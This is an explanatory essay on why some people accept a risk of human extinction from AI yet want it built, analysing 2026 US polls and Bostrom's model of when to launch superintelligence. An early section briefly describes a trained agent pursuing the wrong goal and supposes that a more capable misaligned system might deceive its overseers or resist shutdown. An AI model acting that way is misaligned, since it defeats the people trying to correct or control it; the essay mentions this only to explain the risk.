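# Why people may accept a risk of human extinction from AI and still want it built

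## What the stance is and what it is not

People hold the "build it anyway" stance if they think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) carries a real risk of human extinction and, knowing this, prefer that developers build it without waiting until the risk is gone. For example, a woman might tell a pollster that there is a real chance AI could wipe out humanity, then say a few minutes later that companies should go on developing more advanced AI. She holds the stance if she stands by both answers when she considers them together.

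Only a minority of Americans want AI development to continue. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% of US adults in a September poll for the news outlet Politico favoured a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. That 31% may include people who see no danger at all, so it doesn't show how many Americans accept a risk of extinction and still want AI built.

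### Extinction risk, superintelligence and p(doom)

Extinction risk here means the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The worry is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for the risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise fails. The first would fail if science stalled or the world banned the research. The second would fail if powerful systems had goals that left humans alone, or if humans could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The philosophers argue that each of these ways to survive faces its own serious difficulty.

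The second premise could hold even though nobody plans to build a machine that kills everyone, because developers cannot fully predict what a system will learn in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system "misaligned" when its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might deceive its overseers or resist shutdown to keep pursuing that goal. People could also cause extinction without any misalignment, by using powerful AI to make biological or other weapons. Some experts find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

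People who discuss the danger often give their own estimate of it, called p(doom), for "probability of doom". These estimates are hard to compare because people define doom differently and have different time frames in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Cappelen and his co-authors consider a period of a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice alongside extinction. They note that a stricter definition of doom gives a lower probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of extinction in the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

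Nobody has measured any of these numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the risk at 10% to 20% and calls such estimates a wild guess. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, likewise treats them as experts' best guesses, made without much evidence. Whether the woman in the poll holds the stance depends on the risk she believes in, even if she is wrong about it.

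### Three tests

A person holds the stance if they pass all of these:

1. They give AI-caused extinction a probability that is not negligible.
2. They prefer building AI to not building it, without waiting for the risk to go away.
3. They would keep that preference when reminded of the risk.

The third test is needed because people can give two answers on a questionnaire without ever having considered them together. A fair reminder repeats the person's own answer and adds no argument, for example, "You said there was a one-in-ten chance that this kills everyone. Should companies still go ahead?" Some people will then change their second answer, and it would be wrong to say they had accepted the risk. Others may lower their risk estimate instead, which casts doubt on whether they met the first test.

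The stance has a weak form and a strong form. People who hold the weak form want development to continue, but may accept its present pace or even a slower one. People who hold the strong form want it to go faster despite the risk, so they would oppose a slowdown even if development continued. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 27% of Americans called the pace "about right" and 8% called it "too slow". Those answers fit the weak and strong forms respectively, but they are not about extinction, so they cannot show that anyone holds either form.

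### Five positions that can look the same in a poll

Disbelief is the position most easily mistaken for this stance. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion can truthfully agree that AI "could" destroy humanity, and may then favour continued development without accepting any meaningful risk. Disbelief of some kind is not rare. In the Politico poll, according to The Express Tribune, 26% took AI leaders' warnings of human extinction for marketing.

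Conditional support means wanting AI built only if stated safeguards are met first. A good example is the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The statement, as given in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, would prohibit work on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said that this was not a ban "in the usual sense". A signatory could tell a pollster that AI may cause extinction and that she hopes to see superintelligence one day, but she would still fail the second test because she would wait for those conditions to be met.

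CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that a majority want AI slowed but not stopped. Some of these respondents may want a slower pace so that researchers can remove the danger, and may be unwilling to proceed if they fail, which is conditional support. Others may want a slower pace but still be ready to go ahead with a good part of the danger in place, and they do hold the weak form. Pollsters would have to ask a further question to learn which of the two a person means.

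Resignation means expecting AI to be built whatever one prefers, without wanting it. When asked whether development should continue, a resigned respondent may instead answer whether it will. Expectations and wishes differed sharply in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), where around half of respondents expected advanced AI to arrive quickly with minimal safeguards and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

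An indifferent person agrees that AI could cause human extinction but has no real preference about what anyone should do. If pressed to choose, he may say development should continue because that requires nothing of him. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a June 2026 poll in which 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. The "don't care" in the title probably goes too far. A voter can rank AI low because she doubts an election will change anything about it, and still have a firm view on whether companies should build it.

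### Hard cases

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can count as accepting the risk. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that everyone dies means 80 million expected deaths, which is hard to call negligible. A higher threshold would also exclude many people who take the danger seriously. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute report on a survey from May and June 2026, gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 as 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly. Extinction is a much narrower event, so an informed person could easily put it at 1%. How the person treats the number is a better test than the number itself. If she would make a real sacrifice to remove the risk, such as paying higher taxes for safety research, the risk is not negligible to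 her. She belongs with the disbelievers if by "one per cent" she only means that anything can happen.

A respondent who answers 50% seems to pass the first test easily, but some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Middling figures such as 10% can be ambiguous too. According to the second of the Axios articles, people inside an AI laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while outsiders take it literally, as they would a one-in-ten chance that a plane will crash. The definition does not exclude a respondent who really means even odds, but she has accepted a far larger risk than someone who answers 1%, so any count of people who hold the stance should separate the two.

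Someone who wants AI built only by their own country is harder to classify. It depends on whether they would accept a verified halt that bound every country. If they would, they would prefer that nobody build AI, and they support building it only because a rival would otherwise get there alone. They then fail the second test for AI in general, though they pass it for the narrower choice their government faces. If they would refuse the halt because they want what AI will bring, they hold the stance without qualification. Polls can fail to separate these two positions. In the December 2025 survey described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), 2 in 10 voters preferred rapid advancement, but the answer they chose also gave a reason for it, staying ahead of countries like China.

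Some respondents also have different kinds of AI in mind when they answer different questions. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, observes in Hardin's announcement that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, which is not the same as wanting machines smarter than humans. A woman who thinks of superintelligence when asked about extinction and of cancer screening when asked about development has not accepted a risk of extinction, because her answers concern different kinds of AI.

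"Doom" can also mean that humans lose control over AI without going extinct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that some people may deliberately undermine human control over AI because they think less control is desirable. Someone who welcomes losing control but expects humans to survive may still refuse any real chance of extinction.

### Why the two answers need not contradict each other

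A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still prefer building it to not building it. That preference also depends on what they think would happen if nobody built AI, how good or bad each outcome would be, and how likely each is.

A little arithmetic makes this visible. Let *p* be the probability that building AI causes extinction. Let *B* be the value of a future in which AI goes well, *N* the value of not building it, and *D* the value of extinction. Someone who goes by expected value, meaning the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, prefers to build when

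(1 − *p*)*B* + *pD* > *N*, which is the same as *p* < (*B* − *N*) / (*B* − *D*).

The right-hand side is the highest risk that the person would accept. Here it is for four imaginary people, with invented values:

| What the person thinks | *B* | *N* | *D* | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life without advanced AI is only half as good | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Life without it is nearly as good | 100 | 95 | 0 | 5% |
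| Life without it is half as good, but extinction also costs all future generations | 100 | 50 | −10,000 | about 0.5% |
| If we hold back, a less careful rival builds it at a 20% risk | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20% |

Even if all four put the risk at 10%, the first and fourth would want AI built and the other two would not.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a heart patient who is in danger with or without it. He rejects the common analogy with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to pull the trigger is safe. Whether the patient should agree to the operation depends on her tolerance for risk, how much she values later years of life, and whether a better surgeon is likely to turn up. Bostrom concludes that people now alive should often accept even a high risk from AI, but in his model,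 it is best never to launch it if the initial danger is extreme and waiting does almost nothing to reduce it.

Others with similar hopes disagree with him, and both positions are internally consistent. William Lawrence, a Democratic nominee for the US House in Michigan, said in a video quoted by Common Dreams that AI could be of tremendous benefit to humanity. He also said that even a 5% chance of disasters such as the release of a bioweapon was too great, and he called for a pause.

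Not everyone reasons by expected value. A person may hold that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives at any odds, so she never weighs the benefits against the risk. She would contradict herself only if she then favoured building superintelligence while still believing in the risk. The woman in the poll can be consistent and still badly wrong about the odds, or about what the world would be like without superintelligence.

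A person who accepts the risk may think that benefits such as cures for disease and much longer lives outweigh the danger. She may give little weight to extinction itself, either because she takes a person-affecting view, on which the loss of future people does not count, or because she accepts successionism, the view that replacement of humans by AI would be acceptable or good. She may fear a rival more than AI, as President Donald Trump does when he argues against slowing down because China would gain an advantage. She may believe that someone will build AI anyway and conclude that holding back achieves nothing. Cappelen and colleagues, among others, see a race that no single player can stop. Or she may never have weighed the matter, and may first have to choose when a pollster reminds her of it.

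## How many people hold both views

Perhaps 10 to 20 percent of American adults would tell a pollster both that AI might well destroy humanity and that development should continue. This is a rough estimate, because pollsters usually don't publish how the same people answered both questions. The separate results for each question still set limits. On the most direct measure, at most about a third of Americans can hold both views, and on most measures fewer than a tenth want AI to advance faster despite the danger.

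Much of the evidence comes from September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that a researcher had just quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading US companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. The danger may therefore have been fresh in people's minds when they were polled. However, a Quinnipiac University poll that month found little change since March in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (53%).

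### The main polls

Politico commissioned the poll that comes closest to asking about both views. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. That makes 63%, which news reports rounded up to two thirds. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% who presumably did not know. Some of those who answered "almost certain" may expect AI to destroy humanity, while others may only be sure that it could.

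Respondents also chose between two views of what should happen next. The view that AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks drew 48%, while 31% agreed that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The remaining 21% chose neither. Neither view quite fits someone who wants AI development to continue more slowly, or who wants it only because they fear China, so some people probably chose the closer one.

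Voters for both parties see the danger, but they differ more over what to do about it. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted development to continue. Among Donald Trump's voters the figures were 60%, 44% and 40%. Trump voters may be more willing to continue partly because fewer of them saw a moderate or significant risk. Extreme fears don't explain the difference, since the two groups were about equally likely to be almost certain of the danger. Many other things could contribute, including hope for the benefits and loyalty to a president who plays the danger down.

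The gap between the parties was wider in a YouGov poll for The Economist on 18–21 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans think AI's risks are very serious. Respondents may have had risks other than extinction in mind, so a Republican who was unconcerned about AI's effect on jobs could still have told Politico's pollsters that AI might destroy humanity.

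Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, rather than how likely they thought this was. It found that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% had little or no concern. Concern is a looser measure than likelihood, since people can be very concerned about something they think unlikely, as many parents are about kidnapping.

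The pollsters then offered four options for what US AI companies should do. Thirty per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Only 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. Respondents were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%). Someone who mainly fears misuse may be happy for companies to build powerful AI as long as the wrong people can't get hold of it.

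The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, so the results are a better guide to the views of the whole country than those from a panel of volunteers would be. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

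None of AP-NORC's reported questions is about extinction. On the closest one, around 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation. The two shares add up to about 130%, so at least about three in ten respondents must have rated both as highly important. These goals may conflict, but wanting both doesn't mean that someone would risk human extinction for innovation.

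A CBS News poll published in mid-September has a similar limitation. Most of the Americans surveyed worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most wanted development slowed but not stopped. Some people must have given both answers, because two majorities of the same sample always overlap, but the overlap could be tiny if each majority was narrow. Those who worried about harm also may not have had extinction in mind, since an AI system can harm people without threatening the species.

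### What the totals imply

All these figures are toplines, the shares of all respondents who gave each answer to a single question. Counting the people who hold both views requires a crosstab, a table that shows how people who gave each answer to one question answered another. Toplines can only narrow the range of possible numbers in that table.

In Politico's sample, 63% see at least a moderate risk and 48% want a pause. Even if everyone who wants a pause also sees that risk, the remaining 15% of the sample see it and did not choose a pause, so 15% is the minimum for that combination of answers. These people do not necessarily want AI built, because 21% of the sample chose neither option, and that group could include all of them.

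Of the 100 people, 63 reported at least a moderate risk and 31 want development to continue. All 31 could be among those 63, or all could be among the 37 who did not report that level of risk. The share who hold both views could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 31%.

The same reasoning works for any two answers. If *a* per cent of people give one answer and *b* per cent give another, then the share who give both is

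- at least *a* + *b* − 100, or zero if that is negative;
- at most *a* or *b*, whichever is smaller.

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. They hold only when the same people answered both questions, so limits calculated from one poll's risk figure and another poll's pace figure may not be exact.

Here are three ways in which Politico's totals could have come about, in people per hundred:

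| How the answers go together | Sees the risk: pause | Sees the risk: continue | Sees the risk: neither | Everyone else: pause | Everyone else: continue | Everyone else: neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No overlap | 48 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 31 | 6 |
| The answers are unrelated | 30 | 20 | 13 | 18 | 11 | 8 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 32 | 31 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 21 |

The case with no overlap is hard to believe because it requires that nobody who sees at least a moderate risk wants AI to continue, and that everybody who wants a pause sees at least a moderate risk. Some people probably want a pause for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs. About 15% of the sample gave no estimate of the risk, and many of them may have had no opinion about a pause either. If none of them chose to continue, the 31% who did must come from the 63% who see at least a moderate risk and the 22%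 who see little or none. At least 9% of the sample would then see at least a moderate risk and still want AI to continue.

The greatest possible overlap is even less plausible, because it would mean that nobody who sees little or no danger wants development to continue.

If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be 63% of 31%, or about 20%. That is probably too high, since thinking that AI may destroy humanity is a good reason to want a pause. Suppose instead that people who see the risk are half as likely as everyone else to want development to continue. Let *x* be the share of them who want that. Then

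0.63*x* + 0.37(2*x*) = 0.31,

which gives *x* ≈ 0.23 and an overlap of about 14%. If they are only a third as likely as everyone else, the overlap is about 11%. The estimate of one to two in ten at the start of this section comes from these calculations. No poll has confirmed either ratio, and a much stronger link between fear and wanting a pause would push the figure below 10%.

Fewer people probably hold the "build it anyway" stance than give both answers. Some would change one answer if a pollster reminded them of the other. Others are resigned to AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by Fortune, brought up the film *The Terminator* and said that he could do nothing to control AI and that it was "going to evolve".

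A count that starts from the 63% has one error in the opposite direction, because it leaves out people who told Public First that the risk was "very small". They may have had something like 1% in mind, which can be enough to count as accepting a real risk, and some of them presumably want AI to continue. Those who do are already in the 31%, so including them cannot raise the upper limit.

The table below applies the same limits to other pairs of answers.

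| Poll and group | Sees a danger | What they want | Least overlap | Greatest overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico, all adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk | 31% continue | 0% | 31% |
| Politico, Trump voters | 60% see at least a moderate risk | 40% continue | 0% | 40% |
| Politico, Harris voters | 70% see at least a moderate risk | 28% continue | 0% | 28% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, all adults | 73% concerned about human survival | 23% chose neither stopping nor slowing | 0% | 23% |
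| Quinnipiac University Poll, all adults | 73% concerned about human survival | 47% slow down | 20% | 47% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, all adults | 73% concerned about human survival | 9% oppose safety standards that may slow AI | 0% | 9% |

Sampling error makes all of these limits slightly uncertain. Politico's poll has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, so the true upper limit for all adults could be about 33%. The figures for Trump and Harris voters are less certain because they are based on fewer respondents.

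The Politico totals are even less informative about people with the strongest fears. 37% called the risk significant or destruction almost certain. All of them could have been among the 48% who wanted a pause, in which case the 15% who must have seen a risk without choosing a pause would all have called the risk moderate. It is also possible that many of the 37% wanted to continue.

### People who want AI slowed but not stopped

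Politico's 31% figure may leave out some people who hold the weak form of the stance, because someone who wants slower development could have chosen a pause or neither option.

The Quinnipiac figures suggest that many people could hold both views. Because 73% were concerned about human survival and 47% wanted companies to slow down, at least 20% of adults gave both answers. These people could have answered that companies should stop until safety can be evaluated, but they didn't. This is weak evidence that they wouldn't insist on waiting, since some of them may want a slower pace only so that researchers can remove the danger. This 20% therefore shouldn't be counted among the people who accept a risk of extinction.

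The Quinnipiac totals show much more clearly that many people combine concern with caution. In that poll, 77% of adults wanted companies to stop or slow down, and 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 50% must therefore have held both views, while at most 23% could have been concerned and had any other preference about pace.

### People who want AI to go faster

Only about 8% of adults in AP-NORC's poll said AI was developing too slowly, so by that measure at most about 8% hold the strong form of the stance. The poll's margin of error is 2.9 points for percentages near 50 but about 1.6 points for a figure as small as 8%, so the true share is probably below 10%.

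Many of the 8% may see no danger of extinction. Others may only want the United States to stay ahead of China, since AP-NORC's question was about American AI.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and 9% were opposed. That 9% is close to AP-NORC's 8%, but the two groups may not be the same people. Someone can oppose standards because he expects the government to write bad ones, without wanting faster AI progress. And someone who wants faster progress may accept a small delay for safety tests. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 5% wanted advanced AI as quickly as possible.

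The December 2025 Fox News poll is the exception. In it, 2 in 10 voters favored rapid development, probably because that answer also mentioned competition with China. Men, Republicans and voters aged 65 and over were among the groups more likely to choose it. This broadly matches the later polls, in which Republicans were less likely than Democrats to want a slowdown.

### People who want safety first

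Conditional support is much more common than wanting to speed up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% would stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. They come close to the definition, though some may not want such systems even after an evaluation. An evaluation could also show that the systems are dangerous, and the poll question left open what companies should do in that case.

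It's harder to tell how many of the 86% who back safety standards hold both views. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 59% of adults must be concerned and also support standards that may slow AI down. But supporting a standard doesn't commit anyone to waiting until the danger is gone. Suppose a standard would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. A person could support it, be willing to go ahead with the remaining 5% risk, and so hold the weak form of the stance. We therefore can't conclude from the 86% that at most 14% accept a risk of extinction.

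Questions that ask people to choose between strict and light regulation have the same problem, although they do show which way most people lean. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The 25% is close to the 27% in the AP-NORC poll who were content with the pace and the 31% in Politico's who would continue. The questions differ too much to treat these people as a single group, but between a quarter and a third of the public seems to support continuing without much restraint.

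The Rutgers and Quinnipiac results are especially useful because neither university campaigns on AI. Some other pollsters do, including the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US think tank that advocates regulation. An advocacy group can run a sound survey, but it also chooses the questions and the possible answers. The universities' results are similar to those of the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which majorities thought that the benefits of very advanced AI were good reasons to develop it and that the risks were good reasons not to.

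### Whether anyone has published the joint answer

None of the polls described here seems to have a published table showing how respondents' belief in extinction relates to the pace of AI development they prefer. The detailed tables that pollsters release mostly divide answers by who the respondents are, rather than by how they answered other questions. For example, AIPI's 82-page *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, divides the answers by gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age.

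Results by party don't show how many people hold both views. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see a risk and less likely to want development to continue. This could be because fear makes people want a pause, or because Harris voters lean towards both fear and caution, even if the two answers are unrelated within each group. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how each person answered both questions.

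Rutgers published a related breakdown of worry about AI by how often people use it. Half of Americans said they were worried, as did 48% of daily users. Fear of extinction may likewise do little to reduce support for continuing AI development, in which case the overlap in Politico's poll would be nearer to 20% than to 11%. The comparison is limited, though, because using a chatbot at work is a much smaller commitment than wanting companies to build superintelligence.

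The Argument's poll, described by Jain, also reports how two views overlap, but it pairs belief in extinction with how important voters find AI, not with how fast they want it developed.

Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about both risk and pace in an older study, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). AI experts and registered US voters rated how likely and how severe 18 risks were, from misinformation to the collapse of civilisation, and said which policies they preferred. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more severe than the experts did, and they also wanted slower development. These results compare the two groups, so they don't show whether the most frightened voters most wanted to slow down. The study also predates the public arguments of 2026.

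Public First already has both answers from each of its 2,064 respondents, so it could fill the gap by counting those who see a risk and want to continue. If they make up 14% of the sample, there are about 290 of them, and the margin of error on that 14% would be around 1.5 points. Finding out why they want to continue would take another question, and with only 290 people to answer it, the margin of error on each reason would be about 6 points.

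### Outside the United States

These limits apply only to Americans, and attitudes to AI vary widely between countries. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% more excited than concerned, and 42% equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

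Mixed feelings are common around the world, and Americans are among the more worried. But Pew asked about AI in daily life. A person who is equally excited and concerned may be thinking of better medical care and lost jobs, and have no view on whether AI could end humanity. The share of people who accept a risk of extinction could be higher in countries where enthusiasm for AI is more common, or lower if people there are enthusiastic because they don't believe in the danger.

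## The argument that the benefits are worth the risk

Bostrom's main argument for accepting a high risk of extinction from superintelligence is that everyone alive today is going to die anyway, and superintelligence might prevent that. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence would lengthen the average person's life even if it had a 96% chance of causing extinction. The highest acceptable risk falls to 33% if success would add only 20 years to people's lives. Economists who look mainly at income have arrived at limits below 1%.

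### The premises

Bostrom's argument needs five premises:

1. Without superintelligence, people now alive will die, most of them within a few decades. About 170,000 people die every day.
2. Superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and restore old bodies to youthful health.
3. If it did, everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country.
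4. If it had the wrong goals, it would kill everyone at once.
5. What matters is how long, and how well, people now alive can expect to live.

It follows that superintelligence is worth launching whenever it raises that expectation.

The medical premises are the most speculative. The paper describes regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost and destroying every cell of a tumour without side effects. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that chance never rose with age, they would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Bostrom considers this figure cautious, because superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

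The figure is less cautious in other respects. It assumes that the treatments reach everyone, including people who could not pay for them, and that medicine would make little progress without superintelligence. Because the simple model counts extinction as zero years of life, it also cannot account for outcomes worse than death, such as survival under a cruel regime that controls the AI.

The premise about people now alive is called the person-affecting view. Bostrom adopts it for this paper and leaves the interests of future generations for other work. The next section discusses those interests.

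### Launching now or never

The average person has about 40 years left to live. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, and otherwise gives people 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is the same as *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This is the earlier rule for the highest acceptable risk, with *B* = 1,400, *N* = 40 and *D* = 0.

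The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death now and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

With a constant risk of death, life expectancy is one divided by the yearly risk, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If quality stays the same, the limit is again 97%.

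The highest acceptable risk is much lower if superintelligence improves medicine but cannot stop ageing. If people gained 20 years, they would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good. If quality of life stayed the same and only half of humanity gained the 20 years, the average would be 50 years left and the limit would fall to 20%. With 1,400 years at stake, unequal access makes almost no difference to the limit, because even half of that gain is far more than the 40 years people have now.

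Few people value their lives in quite this way. Bostrom points out that most would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. For most people, ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would live for 1,390. Many also care less about the distant future than about the next few years, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year now, so 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while 40 expected years are worth about 18.

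The paper's equations give these limits for launching now instead of never:

| How people value their remaining years | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- |
| All years count equally | 97% |
| Later years count for less (3% discount rate) | 44% |
| The same, and life becomes twice as good | 72% |
| The same, and each extra year matters less than the last | 61% |

The last row uses a rate of diminishing value that Bostrom takes from research in health economics. All four limits are far above the 10% to 20% risk that Hinton gives. However, the paper's most striking number, 97%, is also among the most sensitive to its assumptions, since one modest change in how much people care about the future lowers it to 44%.

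### When to launch

In practice, people could also launch later, when researchers have made the technology safer. But during each year of delay, some people the technology might have saved would die, as the heart patient might while waiting for a better surgeon.

Bostrom supposes that safety research cuts the risk by the same proportion each year. If *g* is that proportion, the risk shrinks continuously at a rate *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk saves more expected life than the delay costs. The best moment to launch is when the risk has dropped to

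(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk is already lower than that, the best choice is to launch at once. With a discount rate *ρ*, the bottom of the fraction becomes *m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*, so the risk has to fall further first. The formulas give the following waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 50%, with a 3% discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
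| 1% | none | none | 29 years |
| 5% | none | 9 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, waiting makes the launch hardly any safer, and people keep dying in the meantime. Very fast progress soon makes the danger small, so there is no reason to wait longer. The longest waits come at rates in between. At 5% progress a year, the best choice in the model is to wait nine years and then launch with a 32% chance of extinction.

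Discounting the future matters most when progress is slow. It shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch would bring, but barely reduces the value of the years people might lose by dying soon. At a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching today to waiting 29 years. But it can also favor launching earlier if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, because people who discount the future will want the better life to start soon.

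The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 means about 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. The actual figure is about 62 million a year, or 170,000 a day, because deaths are concentrated in old age. Roughly a third as many people would therefore die during a pause of a year or two as the model assumes. With a realistic death rate, the best waits would be longer than those in the table.

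In a more detailed version, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady pace. Until superintelligence is technically possible, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with safety research. He expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for perhaps a year, and then diminishing returns as researchers run out of tractable problems.

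If this is right, a month of delay adds the most safety just after the system is built and before anyone deploys it widely. He summarizes the resulting policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause once the system exists is often a few months or a few years. In many of his scenarios it is also best to speed up the work before then, so that the period of rapid safety progress comes sooner.

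The length of the pause should depend on what researchers learn. In one version of the model, they test the system each time they have cut the risk by another 20%, and it fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A very dangerous system will keep failing, but the test cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing. Testing only helps if the people in charge are prepared to act on a failure, which may be hard for a company with rivals close behind.

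Bostrom only partly supports people who want AI to go faster at every stage, because he favours speed early on and caution at the end. Someone who follows his advice may still hold the "build it anyway" stance, since the pause ends when further waiting would do more harm than good, and the remaining risk can be large.

### What the model does not show

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. It covers only what he calls mundane considerations and leaves out others, such as whether AI systems might have moral status. It also treats the launch date as something a person can choose, although no one controls it and trying to change it may have other effects.

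Many of those effects concern pauses. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance in a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ended. A temporary halt could also become permanent. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes are. He adds that campaigns for a pause could do good even if they failed, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

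Medical progress could also change the answer. If scientists were about to cut age-related decline by 90% without the help of superintelligence, most people now alive would have time to wait. Bostrom calculates that a delay of 50 years would then cause no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would today. Someone who shares all his values but expects such a breakthrough could therefore oppose an early launch.

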